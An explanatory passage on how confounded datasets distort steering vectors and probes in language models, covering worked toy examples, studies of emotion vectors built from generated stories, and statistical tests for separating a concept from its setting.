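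Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, describe a similar case, with an answer label in place of a setting. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was asked to judge whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. It nearly always answered that the statement followed, so it was right on almost all the examples where the statement did follow and wrong on all the contradictions. They built a steering vector from the difference between the model's average activations on its successes and on its failures. Success coincided almost perfectly with the answer label, so the vector amounted to a push towards answering "contradiction".

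Applying the difference of average activations only to problems the model had been failing raised accuracy to 100%, which looked like a repair of the model's reasoning. Applying it to problems the model had already been solving lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%. Using the first principal component of the same activations instead lowered accuracy on those problems to 44.2%, a similar result, as the algebra predicts.

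So far the classifier has done at least as well as the averages. The averages can do better when the collection is balanced but the hospital's direction is not at right angles to fear's. Suppose a hospital adds (1, 3) instead of (0, 3), perhaps because reading about hospitals is slightly frightening. Since the collection is balanced, the difference of averages is still exactly (1, 0). The Fisher direction is now proportional to (2.5, −0.75), because a negative weight on the second axis cancels most of what hospitals contribute on the first.

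The classifier's vector, (2.5, −0.75), is better for reading fear from an activation, because a hospital raises its score only a tenth as much as fear does. With the average's vector, (1, 0), a hospital raises the score as much as fear does. The average is better for steering, because adding (1, 0) to an activation adds only fear, while adding (2.5, −0.75) also pushes the text away from hospitals. Marks and Tegmark make this argument for truth, with a second property that varies independently of it.

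Their steering results fit the argument in one model and only weakly in another. Steering with the difference of averages, learned from the city statements, scored 0.77 for making the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true. Logistic regression trained on the same statements scored 0.13, although the two methods classified the test statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Im and Li also found averages better for steering. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests or seeking wealth. Mean accuracy was 75% when steering with the difference of averages and 57% with a classifier's direction. The two texts in each of their pairs contained the same question, so a difference in subject matter is unlikely to have favoured either method.

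### Principal components

Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variation without using the labels. Balancing the dataset removes the correlation between setting and label, but the stories still take place in different settings, so the first component can still reflect the setting. In the balanced version of the example, with hospitals at (0, 3) again, the variance on the fear axis is 0.25 from fear (half the texts are at 0 and half at 1) plus 0.25 from noise, or 0.5 in total. The variance on the hospital axis is 3² × 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The first component is therefore the hospital axis, which is at a right angle to the fear axis.

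The table gives each method's cosine with the fear axis as the skew increases.

| Fear texts / joy texts in hospitals | Difference of averages | Fisher direction | First component of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The first principal component tracks the hospital setting throughout, so it aligns more closely with fear as fear occurs more often in hospitals. A researcher who checked the component by how well it separated the labels would therefore be reassured by the datasets in which setting and label are most confounded.

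*SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering techniques, includes both the difference of averages and the first principal component of the pooled activations. In Im and Li's comparison, the first principal component gave a mean accuracy of 53% on the seven behaviours, 22 percentage points below the difference of averages. For one behaviour, willingness to accept correction, they plotted the activations and found that the direction of greatest variation was nearly at a right angle to the direction that separated the two kinds of answer.

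In the balanced example the concept is the second component, so a researcher who keeps several components may well capture it. That may be why the comparison by Xenos and colleagues, who used several components of the target texts' own activations, is more favorable to principal components. On a benchmark of basic emotions, these components steered Llama-3.1-8B better than a difference of averages did (64.7 against 58.6 out of 100), but steered Gemma-2-9B slightly worse (77.5 against 78.9).

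The first component can match the concept if little else varies. Marks and Tegmark built collections of short statements that all followed one template, and true and false statements separated clearly along the first two components. But when they used the activation at the last word instead of the closing full stop, the components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, so all those ending in "China" appeared together whether true or false. For number comparisons, they used only values between 51 and 99, because the size of the numbers dominated the leading components when smaller ones were included.

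In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) deliberately added an irrelevant difference to a set of film reviews. They first made two copies of each review, one ending with the claim that it was positive and the other with the claim that it was negative. They subtracted one copy's activations from the other's and used the first principal component of these differences to classify the reviews. With DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B, this identified sentiment well. They then appended "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word in both copies. Accuracy for sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the component now separated the Banana reviews from the Shed reviews. Sentiment was still visible among the top three components, but it was less prominent than the added word.

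The words were random and balanced, so they could not have confounded a difference of averages between positive and negative reviews. In a second test, Farquhar and colleagues inserted something closer to what real texts contain, the opinion of a character called Alice. Her opinion was also random, and the method identified it instead of the review's sentiment.

A purely additive model does not fully explain the Banana experiment. Both copies of a review ended in the same word, so the effect of "Banana" on its own should have cancelled in the subtraction, apart from small effects of rescaling. The remaining effect was probably an interaction, in which the word changed the activation by one amount after "positive" and by another after "negative". Pairing texts therefore removes the effect a shared setting has on its own, but not its interaction with whatever differs between the two texts.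 *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes more generally that any unwanted feature still present in the differences can dominate their first principal component.

Im and Li point out another weakness of taking principal components of paired differences. The technique normally begins by subtracting the mean, which for paired differences is the concept vector. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the subtraction would leave nothing, and there would be no first component. In real data, the first component describes how the differences vary from pair to pair. In their comparison, its mean accuracy was 53%, no better than that of the first component of all activations.

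Components of the label averages behave differently, and balance does protect them. Suppose a researcher has twelve emotions instead of two and averages the activations for each emotion before looking for components. The average for emotion e is

average(e) = b + cₑ + Σ pₑₖ sₖ + Σ pₑₖ iₑₖ

where pₑₖ is the share of that emotion's texts in setting k. If every emotion appears equally often in every setting, the setting term is the same for all twelve averages and disappears when the technique subtracts their mean. The interactions cancel as before, so the components can reflect only differences between emotions, plus whatever noise the averages retain. In the two-label example, the averages (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5) differ only along the fear axis. With the 90/10 skew they are (1, 2.7) and (0, 0.3), and their one component is the same faulty vector (1, 2.4) as before. A component that runs from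 fear to joy across such averages is thus only as trustworthy as the spread of settings in the texts behind them.

### A formality vector that wrote about the Senate

Steering can expose a mixed-in setting that a probe's accuracy would hide.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, met this problem with LLaDA, a model that writes by filling in masked words over repeated passes instead of working from left to right. They wanted to control how formal its text was. Their examples came from an existing collection of sentences that people had rated for formality, of which they used 2,500 formal and 2,500 informal ones. The method was a variant of the difference of averages:

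1. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, re-expresses each activation as a set of features, few of which are active at once.
2. For each feature, subtract its average over the informal sentences from its average over the formal ones, and divide by its typical spread within a label.
3. Keep the 20 features with the largest results.
4. While the model writes, add to each of these features a multiple of its difference of averages.

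Neutral openings such as "I think this is" led LLaDA to write something like a review. When steered towards formality, the model got stuck repeating "president of the Senate" instead of writing formal reviews.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the source of the sentences. The features came from news articles and government proceedings, so they captured legislative terms and news style as well as formality. In the notation above, political subjects made up a larger share of the formal sentences than of the informal ones, and the vector included the difference. Steps 2 and 3 do not prevent this, since a feature for politics passes the test as easily as one for formality if it separates the two groups.

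Zhou and colleagues listed the words that each feature most strongly promotes in the model's output, and these words support the explanation. In SEDD, a smaller model for which they used the same sentences, one of the top three formality features promoted "Treaty", "NATO" and "Yugoslavia", and another promoted "liberal", "government" and "privatization". The second feature was also among the top three for telling business news from sports news. In MDLM, another small model, a feature for words such as "Securities" and "regulatory" also marked both business news and formality.

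For LLaDA, they replaced the sentences with film reviews, which an existing classifier sorted into formal and informal. The examples for both labels were now the kind of text the model was writing. This made the dataset much smaller, because only 263 of 20,000 reviews were clearly informal, so they could use only 263 of each. It is hard to say how well this fixed the original problem, because LLaDA's reviews were already mostly formal and the main experiments steered it towards informality instead.

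The new dataset also seems to have a confound. With it, none of LLaDA's top three formality features was obviously political, but one, which promotes "commended" among other words, was also among its top three features for positive reviews. Formal reviewers may be kinder, or reviewers may use more formal language when they praise something. Steering towards positive sentiment can also make text more formal. When Zhou and colleagues did this in SEDD with 20 features learned from film reviews, the text's average formality score rose from 58 to 90 out of 100.

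## Emotion vectors built from generated stories

Zhou and colleagues worked with existing sentences, so they had to accept whatever topics came with each label. Researchers who have a language model write the texts can give every label the same topics. Sofroniew and colleagues did this on a very large scale to build emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Others have since repeated the work with different models, stories and even photographs, which makes it possible to see how much the vectors depend on the material used to build them.

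### One hundred shared topics

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 one-sentence topics, such as a neighbour starting a renovation or a chef receiving a harsh review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories for every combination of topic and emotion, or 1,200 per emotion and 205,200 in all. The model was told to avoid the emotion word and its direct synonyms, and to convey the feeling through the character's behaviour, bodily sensations, speech and thoughts, or through "situational context and environmental descriptions".

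They computed the vectors as follows:

1. Run the model on each story and record the activations at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Average the activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. Average the results over all the stories for one emotion.
4. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions.

They also projected out the main components of emotionally neutral text, which did not change their main findings.

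The stories for each emotion cover the same topics in the same proportions, so the topics cancel out, as in the balanced case worked out earlier. For example, the topic of meeting an ex at a friend's wedding has as many grief-stricken stories as joyful ones.

### The same topic in different scenes

A topic is only one sentence, though, so the writing model has to invent the rest of the story. The paper's appendix prints five randomly chosen stories for each of twelve emotions, and some of these stories share a topic.

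| Topic | Emotion | Scene |
|---|---|---|
| A grandmother's engagement ring turns up in a pawn shop | Desperate | A man who can't pay his rent comes to pawn his electronics and sees the ring |
| | Happy | A man in high spirits spots the ring, buys it and takes the long, sunny way back to his office |
| | Guilty | A man who pawned the ring himself, on a weekend in Las Vegas, is due to marry in six weeks |
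| Someone's childhood tree is gone | Surprised | A man touring a retirement community looks for his magnolia and finds a courtyard |
| | Happy | A woman learns that her willow has made way for a new wing of a children's hospital |
| | Guilty | A man hears that developers have bought the land where a dead friend's sycamore stood, which he had stopped visiting |

The topic is balanced here, but the scene is not. To see what this does to a vector, let rₑⱼ be the share of emotion e's stories that contain some scene detail j, and let r̄ⱼ be the average share over all the emotions. If the detail adds dⱼ to an activation, then, leaving out noise,

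vₑ = cₑ + Σ (rₑⱼ − r̄ⱼ) dⱼ

where cₑ is the effect of the emotion itself, relative to the average emotion.

A detail confined to one topic barely affects an emotion vector. If all twelve guilty ring stories mentioned Las Vegas and no other stories did, the guilt vector would contain about 0.01 of the effect of Las Vegas. But if 40% of the desperate stories involved money trouble, compared with 5% of all stories, the desperation vector would contain 0.35 of the effect of money trouble, and using a thousand topics instead of a hundred would not reduce it. Comparing topics would not expose the problem, because money trouble would accompany desperation in every topic, just as a real effect of the emotion would.

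Some of these differences are part of the emotion rather than confounds. A guilty character needs something to feel guilty about, so secretly pawning the ring is part of the guilt in much the same way that perceived danger is part of fear. The happy man's sunny walk is a confound, because he could have been just as happy in the rain. The stories contain both kinds of detail, so the average includes both.

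The words each vector promotes in the model's output hint at this. For "sad", the top five include "grief", "tears" and "lonely". For "desperate", they include "urgent" but also "bankrupt", which describes a situation rather than a feeling. Two of the five printed stories for "desperate" involve a lost job or unpaid rent. This evidence is only suggestive, because people do become desperate about money and the model may have learned that association before it read these stories. Sixty stories out of 205,200 also can't show how often scenes follow emotions, or how much they affect the vectors. Holding the scene constant requires texts matched more closely than by topic, as in the later AIPsy-Affect dataset.

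### Evidence that the vectors follow emotion

In the first of several checks on what their vectors respond to, Sofroniew and colleagues scored each token of the training stories and found the highest scores in the parts that would let a reader infer the emotion. A vector for a story's general subject would have scored more evenly. But readers often infer the emotion from the scene. In the desperate ring story, the first clue is a bounced rent cheque, where a vector for money trouble would also score highly.

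They then applied the vectors to public documents and chat logs unrelated to the stories, and the highest-scoring passages illustrated the right emotions. They also wrote twelve user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, and the matching vectors generally responded most. In the desperation message, the user has been out of work for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. Eviction is also one of the 100 story topics, but the stories for every emotion use it, so the topic alone would not favour desperation. The empty savings account is harder to rule out as a cause of the response. Like most real text, these messages pair emotions with their usual situations, so a vector that represents typical situations could also pass this test.

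The more convincing prompts change only a number. In one pair, a user who feels great reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector responded more to the higher dose, especially just before the reply. The setting and nearly all the words are the same in both prompts, so they can't explain the difference.

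However, the number changes how dangerous the situation is, and the user shows no fear in either version. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the response as the model's assessment of the situation. The result therefore rules out a vector that only detects certain words or places, but not one that detects danger, which presumably occurs in many of the fear stories. Another prompt changes one word, saying that a couple's marriage has been going either "good" or "hard", and then describes the same anniversary party. The "happy" vector's activation was higher after "good", up to the start of the reply. These tests are well designed, but they cover only a few of the 171 emotions.

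Steering gave mixed evidence on whether the vectors contain events from the stories. If they do, adding one might make the model describe those events. When asked "What just happened?", the steered model replied that it had no context, as it did without steering. That test is easy to pass, because a question with no conversation before it has an obvious answer. When asked "How does he feel?", the steered model did invent situations. With the "nervous" vector, it described a man waiting for a doctor to speak, and with the "desperate" vector, someone who had called 58 times. The unsteered model also invented a man, with a slumped posture, so some invention is normal for this prompt. One printed reply per emotion is too few to tell whether the doctor came from the stories or from the model's general knowledge of what makes people nervous.

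One failed probe shows why the checks on outside text were necessary. Sofroniew and colleagues trained the probe to recognise a speaker's emotion in generated dialogues, including ones in which the speaker hides the emotion or talks about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it picked the right emotion from 15 options 39% to 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But the passages it scored highest in ordinary documents contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspected it had learned quirks of the training data.

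They write that the story vectors "are likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". They also warn that vectors made from stories may be biased towards stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion.

### Another model reads the same kind of stories

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure with the base version of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights. The base version has not been trained as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones from the published topics and instructions. Hollowell checked a sample of 300 and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion.

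The emotions had much the same arrangement. The first principal component of the vectors explained 26.7% of their variance, compared with about 27% in Claude, and again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. The arrangement therefore doesn't depend on one particular model or batch of stories, but it could still depend on Claude having written both collections. If Claude habitually gives desperate characters money trouble, both collections will contain that pattern, and the two models' vectors will be similar partly because of it. Hollowell therefore limits the claim to emotion as Claude writes it in fiction, and lists testing stories by another model or by people as future work.

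Much of the arrangement is already present in the stories' vocabulary. Hollowell averaged the fixed lists of numbers that Gemma assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, using the tokens in the stories. In the resulting vectors, "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 in the layer used for the main analysis. The pattern of similarities among all 171 emotions was also close to that layer's, scoring 0.88 where 1 means identical. This fits Barenholtz's finding that averaged word vectors can identify emotions. Hollowell's result doesn't show which words are responsible, and both "trembled" and "rent" could contribute.

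The replication also complicates the evidence from unseen documents. Hollowell found that high-scoring regions of text were usually emotional, but most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" were not. Some came from citations, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both. For 52.6% of the vectors, the highest-scoring token was a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word. This happened even more often with random directions, so the problem comes partly from looking at extreme scores. Still, a few well-chosen passages can make a vector seem to track its emotion more closely than it does.

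Sixteen vectors for fear-related words shared most of their highest-scoring places, and Hollowell compares the group to a single detector of racing hearts. The story instructions may have contributed to this overlap. They ban the word for the emotion and call for physical sensations instead, so the fear stories probably mention racing hearts often. If so, the vectors partly capture a way of writing, and balancing the topics could not have prevented this.

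A follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), tested whether the vectors depend on particular topics. It covers six versions of Gemma 2, in three sizes, with and without training as an assistant. It built one version's vectors from stories on 50 of the topics and another version's from stories on the other 50. It then fitted a rotation between the two sets using four fifths of the emotions and checked whether the rotation mapped each remaining emotion to its counterpart. All 32 comparisons passed, so the arrangement of emotions carries over to new topics.

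Just counting words, without a language model or a fitted rotation, worked as well, matching about 88% of the emotions across the two halves of the topics. Removing the emotion names made no difference. Hollowell concludes that vocabulary alone is enough for strong performance on this task. The two halves also cover different topics but were both written by Claude, so its recurring scenes and phrases for each emotion would appear in both.

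### How stable valence and arousal are

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). Rage is unpleasant and high in arousal, while serenity is pleasant and low in arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the first two principal components of their vectors with human ratings from 1977, which cover 45 of the 171 emotions. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. In Hollowell's replication, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.67.

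The match with arousal depends on which emotions go into the analysis, although it looks just as good in both models. When Hollowell recomputed the components from random sets of 27 emotions, using the same stories and vectors, arousal moved off the second component in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43. The match also appeared only in the later part of the network. Hollowell therefore counts valence as replicated, but not arousal.

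This is probably because the second and third components hold similar shares of the variance in Gemma (13.4% and 11.6%), so leaving out some emotions can easily swap or mix them. The first component holds twice as much as the second, so it is harder to displace. Arousal can still be recovered from the vectors, since a fit to the human ratings that combined several components reached a correlation of 0.89. But whether a single component represents arousal depends on which emotions are included.

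The choice of layer can matter almost as much as the size of the model. In Hollowell's follow-up, the correlation with valence stayed between 0.71 and 0.78 in all six models, while the correlation with arousal ranged from 0.36 to 0.67. In the smallest base model, the correlation with arousal rose from 0.50 to 0.66 between one layer and the next. That rise is almost as large as the difference between the smallest and largest base models.

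A stable component can still reflect scenes as well as feelings if Claude's pleasant stories regularly include more sunny walks and its unpleasant ones more unpaid rent. Using fewer emotions or a different layer would not remove that difference, so testing the writer's influence requires stories by a different writer.

### Different writers

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) ran that test with two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each model generated nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then processed both collections. The table gives the highest correlation with human ratings that any layer reached.

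| Model reading the stories | Component and rating | Stories by Apertus | Stories by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | First, valence | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | First, valence | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Apertus-8B | Second, arousal | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Second, arousal | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Valence appeared in all four combinations. Arousal was at least twice as strong with Gemma's stories, whichever model read them. The effect must therefore come from the stories, rather than from each model understanding its own writing best. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more physical signs of arousal, but did not analyse the texts to check.

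The collections are also small. Nine stories per emotion can't cover a hundred topics, and a detail in one story has a weight of 1/9 in the emotion's average, compared with 1/1,200 in the original study. With one collection per writer, some of the difference could be due to chance. Both writers are also language models and may share habits that a person would not have.

Comparing separate studies would be even less reliable. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that five families of small models arranged 21 emotions similarly when the method was the same, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But varying eight details of one extraction method, such as the layer, the token position and the number of samples, lowered the agreement within a model to 0.02 or 0.03. If two studies use different stories and get different results, the difference may therefore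 come from the method rather than the stories, unless the researchers kept everything else the same.

### Stories compared with pictures

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, used much the same method but changed the material more drastically. They studied six emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) in three models that accept both text and images. Their sources were three collections of stories from different language models, two collections of photographs of real faces, and two sets of generated images showing portraits and emotional scenes. For each model, they built a separate set of emotion vectors from each source.

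Xing and colleagues found that the pattern of similarities among the six emotion vectors depended more on the source than on the model. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern, the median was 0.95 for two models given the same source, but 0.66 for one model given two different sources. In all three models, RAF-DB, a collection of faces, placed disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger than most other sources did. A researcher who used only RAF-DB might have attributed this to how the models represent emotion, and repeating the analysis in the other two models would have seemed to confirm it.

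These medians combine stories with images, so they don't show how much the three story collections differ. Six emotions also give only 15 pairs to compare. The first component again followed valence fairly consistently, while the match with arousal varied among both the story and the image sources. A picture of a face shows little of a setting, so the scenes in stories can't be the only reason valence appears. But happiness is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six, and a component that only separated it from the other five would also correlate with valence.

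Vectors for the same emotion from text and from images had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31 within a model. Much of each vector therefore depends on the kind of material, though the comparison can't separate the effect of setting from the effect of processing text rather than images. The two sets still had similar arrangements of emotions relative to one another. Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation from one set to the other using five emotions, then used it to predict the vector for the sixth. With one of the photograph collections and both sets of generated images, the predicted vector had a cosine similarity of 0.29 to 0.53 with the real one, better than chance in all 27 comparisons. With RAF-DB, only four of nine comparisons with text were better than chance.

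Xing and colleagues also added the text vectors to a model's activations while it processed a photograph of a face. This made the model more likely to name the matching emotion and less likely to name the others, and the effect was about as strong as with vectors made from images. Information about a story's scene would be little help in interpreting a face, so this effect probably comes from a part of the vector that represents the emotion. The rest of the vector might not affect how the model interprets faces but still affect a story when the same vector is used to steer it.

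## Measuring whether a score follows the setting or the concept

Comparing writers and sources shows that emotion vectors depend partly on the texts used to build them, but neither this comparison nor a score's accuracy shows how much of the score comes from the setting. Klein's argument about the half-point hospital bonus showed that a score combining the concept with a smaller amount of the confound can rank every text as accurately as one that follows the concept alone. Collecting more texts does not help tell such scores apart. The researcher needs labels for the confound, or pairs of texts in which only the confound changes.

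A probe can do well on a concept that the activations do not contain. Kumar and colleagues trained a network whose internal representation left out a concept, then trained a probe to detect that concept. When the concept was unrelated to the network's main task, the probe was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose as the concept became more correlated with the task, because the probe could use the task's feature instead.

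Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found something similar in an image classifier. They trained probes for 148 objects, such as horses. For each object, they gathered images that the probe had wrongly accepted as containing it, and trained a second probe with those images as its positive examples. The second probes identified the objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Because each second probe was trained on the first one's mistakes, the two were bound to be somewhat similar. The experiment therefore supports the claim that accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe detects more strongly than the claim that ordinary probes mostly detect an object's surroundings.

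### Dividing the variation between setting and emotion

If every emotion occurs in every setting, a researcher can work out how much of a score's variation goes with each. Suppose a principal component gives six equally large groups of stories these average scores:

| | Fear | Joy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Wedding | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| Office | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | −1 | 0 |

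The overall average is zero, so the total variation is the sum of the squared scores:

- Total: 25 + 9 + 9 + 25 + 1 + 1 = 70.
- Setting: replace each score with its setting's average and square again, which gives 4 × 16 + 2 × 0 = 64.
- Emotion: do the same with the emotion averages, which gives 6 × 1 = 6.

The setting accounts for 64 of the 70 units and the emotion for 6. Nothing is left over for an interaction between the two.

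A researcher whose dataset held only frightened patients and happy wedding guests would see scores of 5 and −5, a perfect separation by emotion. But the variation in such a dataset can't be divided between setting and emotion, because the setting averages account for all 50 units of it and so do the emotion averages.

The component partly reflects emotion, since fear scores two points above joy in every setting. It could work for comparing hospital stories with one another. It would be a poor measure of fear across settings, because moving from a wedding to a hospital changes the score four times as much as changing from joy to fear.

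Statisticians call this calculation an analysis of variance, and neuroscientists have used it to interpret recordings from brain cells. In *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) applied it to recordings from monkeys that felt two vibrations on a fingertip and reported which was faster. They divided each component's variation among the stimulus, the decision, the interaction of the two, and changes over time common to all conditions. They called the largest share the demixing index. It averaged 0.76 over the first 15 ordinary principal components, so a typical component mixed several factors. The invented fear component would have a high index, 0.91, even though it mostly reflects the wrong factor.

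Unequal group sizes can distort the calculation. Kobak and colleagues give an example in which two factors affect two neurons independently. With ten data points for each combination of factors, the neurons' activity is uncorrelated. With ten for two of the combinations and a hundred for the other two, the correlation is 0.8, purely because of the counts. To correct for this, they average the data within each combination and then weight the averages equally.

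Missing combinations are a worse problem, because only an extra assumption can fill them. In *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), some cells in a table of languages and emotions were empty because a model had recognised too few examples correctly. The paper filled them by fitting one effect per language and one per emotion, and assuming that the two add. If the table above had no frightened wedding guests, such a fit would predict −5 + 2 = −3 for them. That prediction is correct only because the table has no interaction. If fear had an unusual effect at weddings, the prediction would be wrong, and we could not detect the error from the remaining data.

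Small groups also make the averages noisy, which adds variation to every factor. Kobak and colleagues point out that each factor receives noise in proportion to its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of averages that can vary independently. With two emotions and twenty settings, emotion has one degree of freedom, setting has 19 and the interaction has 19. A component made of pure noise would appear to be 49% setting and 3% emotion. They estimate the noise from the spread within each group and subtract it.

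Researchers can also compare activations directly. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) wrote 96 vignettes without emotion words, covering eight emotions with three topic domains each and four vignettes per domain. Grief, for example, appeared in stories of bereavement, ruined careers and ended relationships. Probes distinguished the eight emotions with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99. Keeman then tested whether vignettes with the same emotion but different domains had more similar activations than vignettes with different emotions. None of the 48 tests, one for each emotion in each of six models, was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

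That failure is weak evidence, because for most emotions the test had only a 20 to 40% chance of detecting differences of the size observed. Keeman estimates that a proper test would need about three times as many vignettes. The strongest results were for grief in two models from different families, with uncorrected p-values of 0.006 and 0.004. So a collection large enough for a nearly perfect probe can still be too small to show whether activations group by emotion or by topic.

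### Comparing texts that share a label

Comparing texts that have the same label but different settings, such as texts about frightened patients and frightened wedding guests, helps show whether a fear score follows the setting. A correlation between the score and hospitals across all texts does not prove confounding. If 90% of the fear texts and 10% of the joy texts take place in hospitals, even a perfect fear score will be higher in hospitals on average.

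Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, turned this comparison into a significance test. For a fear score it would work roughly as follows:

1. Keep each text's score and emotion label, but shuffle the setting tags in a way that preserves their relation to the labels. With two labels, it is enough to shuffle the tags among the fear texts and, separately, among the joy texts.
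2. Measure how closely the scores vary with the shuffled tags.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a relation at least as strong as the real tags do.

The test needs no retraining and also handles continuous confounds, such as age or text length. Spisak applied it to models that make predictions from brain scans, using data from 1,865 people. In several cases it detected confounding even after the researchers had applied current methods for removing it.

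A p-value shows whether a score depends on the setting but not how strongly. For the strength, Klein computes how well the score separates texts with the confound from texts without it, once among the positive texts and once among the negative ones, and averages the two distances from guessing:

leak = ½ (|AUROC₁ − 0.5| + |AUROC₀ − 0.5|)

The leak is 0 if the score is unrelated to the confound within each label, and 0.5 if the score perfectly separates the confound's two values. For hospitals and weddings in the table above, it is 0.5.

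Coarse labels make both measures less reliable. Suppose the frightened patients are facing death while the frightened office workers have missed a deadline. The patients are more afraid, so a good fear score should be higher for them, but this difference would count as a leak from the setting. A researcher could have people rate how intense the fear is and compare only texts with similar ratings, though this requires more texts in every setting.

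In another test, Klein computes the AUROC for the concept on only the exceptions, which here are joyful hospital stories and fearful wedding stories. In the table, the fearful wedding guests score −3 and the joyful patients score 3, so the AUROC falls from 1 on the usual pairings to 0 on the reversed ones. The author-identification test in which two groups of writers swapped topics used the same principle.

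A flawed score can still have a high AUROC on reversed pairings. A score that only rose at weddings and fell in hospitals would rank these texts perfectly without detecting any fear, which is why Klein treats the measure as a stress test. A score with a moderate confound can also pass. With the half-point bonus for hospitals, the terrified groom scores 1 and the relieved patient 0.5, which is still the right order. In data with little noise, the test detects a confound only when its effect is larger than the concept's.

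### How far the setting alone can go

The easiest check is to predict the emotion label from the setting tag alone, without using a language model's activations. In the collection where 90% of the fear texts and 10% of the joy texts are set in hospitals, a random fear text is in a hospital and a random joy text at a wedding 81% of the time. In another 18% of cases both texts have the same setting, and these ties count as half. The tag alone therefore has an AUROC of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The faulty difference of averages worked out earlier for this collection reached 0.94, only 0.04 higher.

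*Judging by the Cover* (2026) applied the same idea by training a simple classifier on six surface features to predict the labels in 15 evaluation datasets. The AUROC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a collection of accurate and made-up answers, apparently because the made-up answers are much longer. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the AUROC was 0.641. The paper used AUROC because accuracy can look high just because one label is much more common, as it was in two of the datasets.

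If nobody has labelled the settings, word counts are a possible substitute, but they mix setting with concept. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell whether people or AI systems had written German texts, and compared them with classifiers based on words, letter sequences and surface statistics. The word-based classifiers also separated the two groups well. Recognising a topic could not explain the result, because Laubrock kept each human text and the AI texts derived from it together in either training or testing. In a dataset where the fearful texts are set in hospitals and the joyful ones at weddings, a word-based classifier could succeed by using "nurse", which indicates the setting, or "trembled", which indicates fear.

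All these baselines describe the dataset. They show that a probe could have used the confound, which is different from showing that it did. A test by Chaibub Neto (2018), in *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning*, retrains the classifier itself. It was designed for medical diagnosis, where patients and healthy volunteers often differ in age or sex. Applied to emotion, the steps are:

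1. Within each setting, shuffle the emotion labels among the texts. If 90% of the hospital texts had the label "fear" before, 90% still do, but they are now random hospital texts.
2. Do this separately for the training and test texts, then train a new probe and test it.
3. Repeat many times and compare the results with the original probe's.

The shuffling destroys any link between a text's label and its emotional content beyond what the setting predicts. A probe trained on such labels can only succeed by recognising the setting. Chaibub Neto illustrated the possible outcomes with simulated data:

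| Link between confound and label | Does the label itself affect the data? | AUROC with real labels | AUROC with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (correlation 0.8) | Yes | About 0.98 | Close to 0.9 |
| Moderate to strong (correlation 0.6) | No | About 0.75 | About the same |
| None | Yes | Above 0.8 | About 0.5 |

In the second case, the classifier has detected only the confound, although an AUROC of 0.75 would look like a modest success. If every hospital text is about fear and every wedding text about joy, shuffling within settings leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the test rightly gives no evidence that the probe detects emotion.

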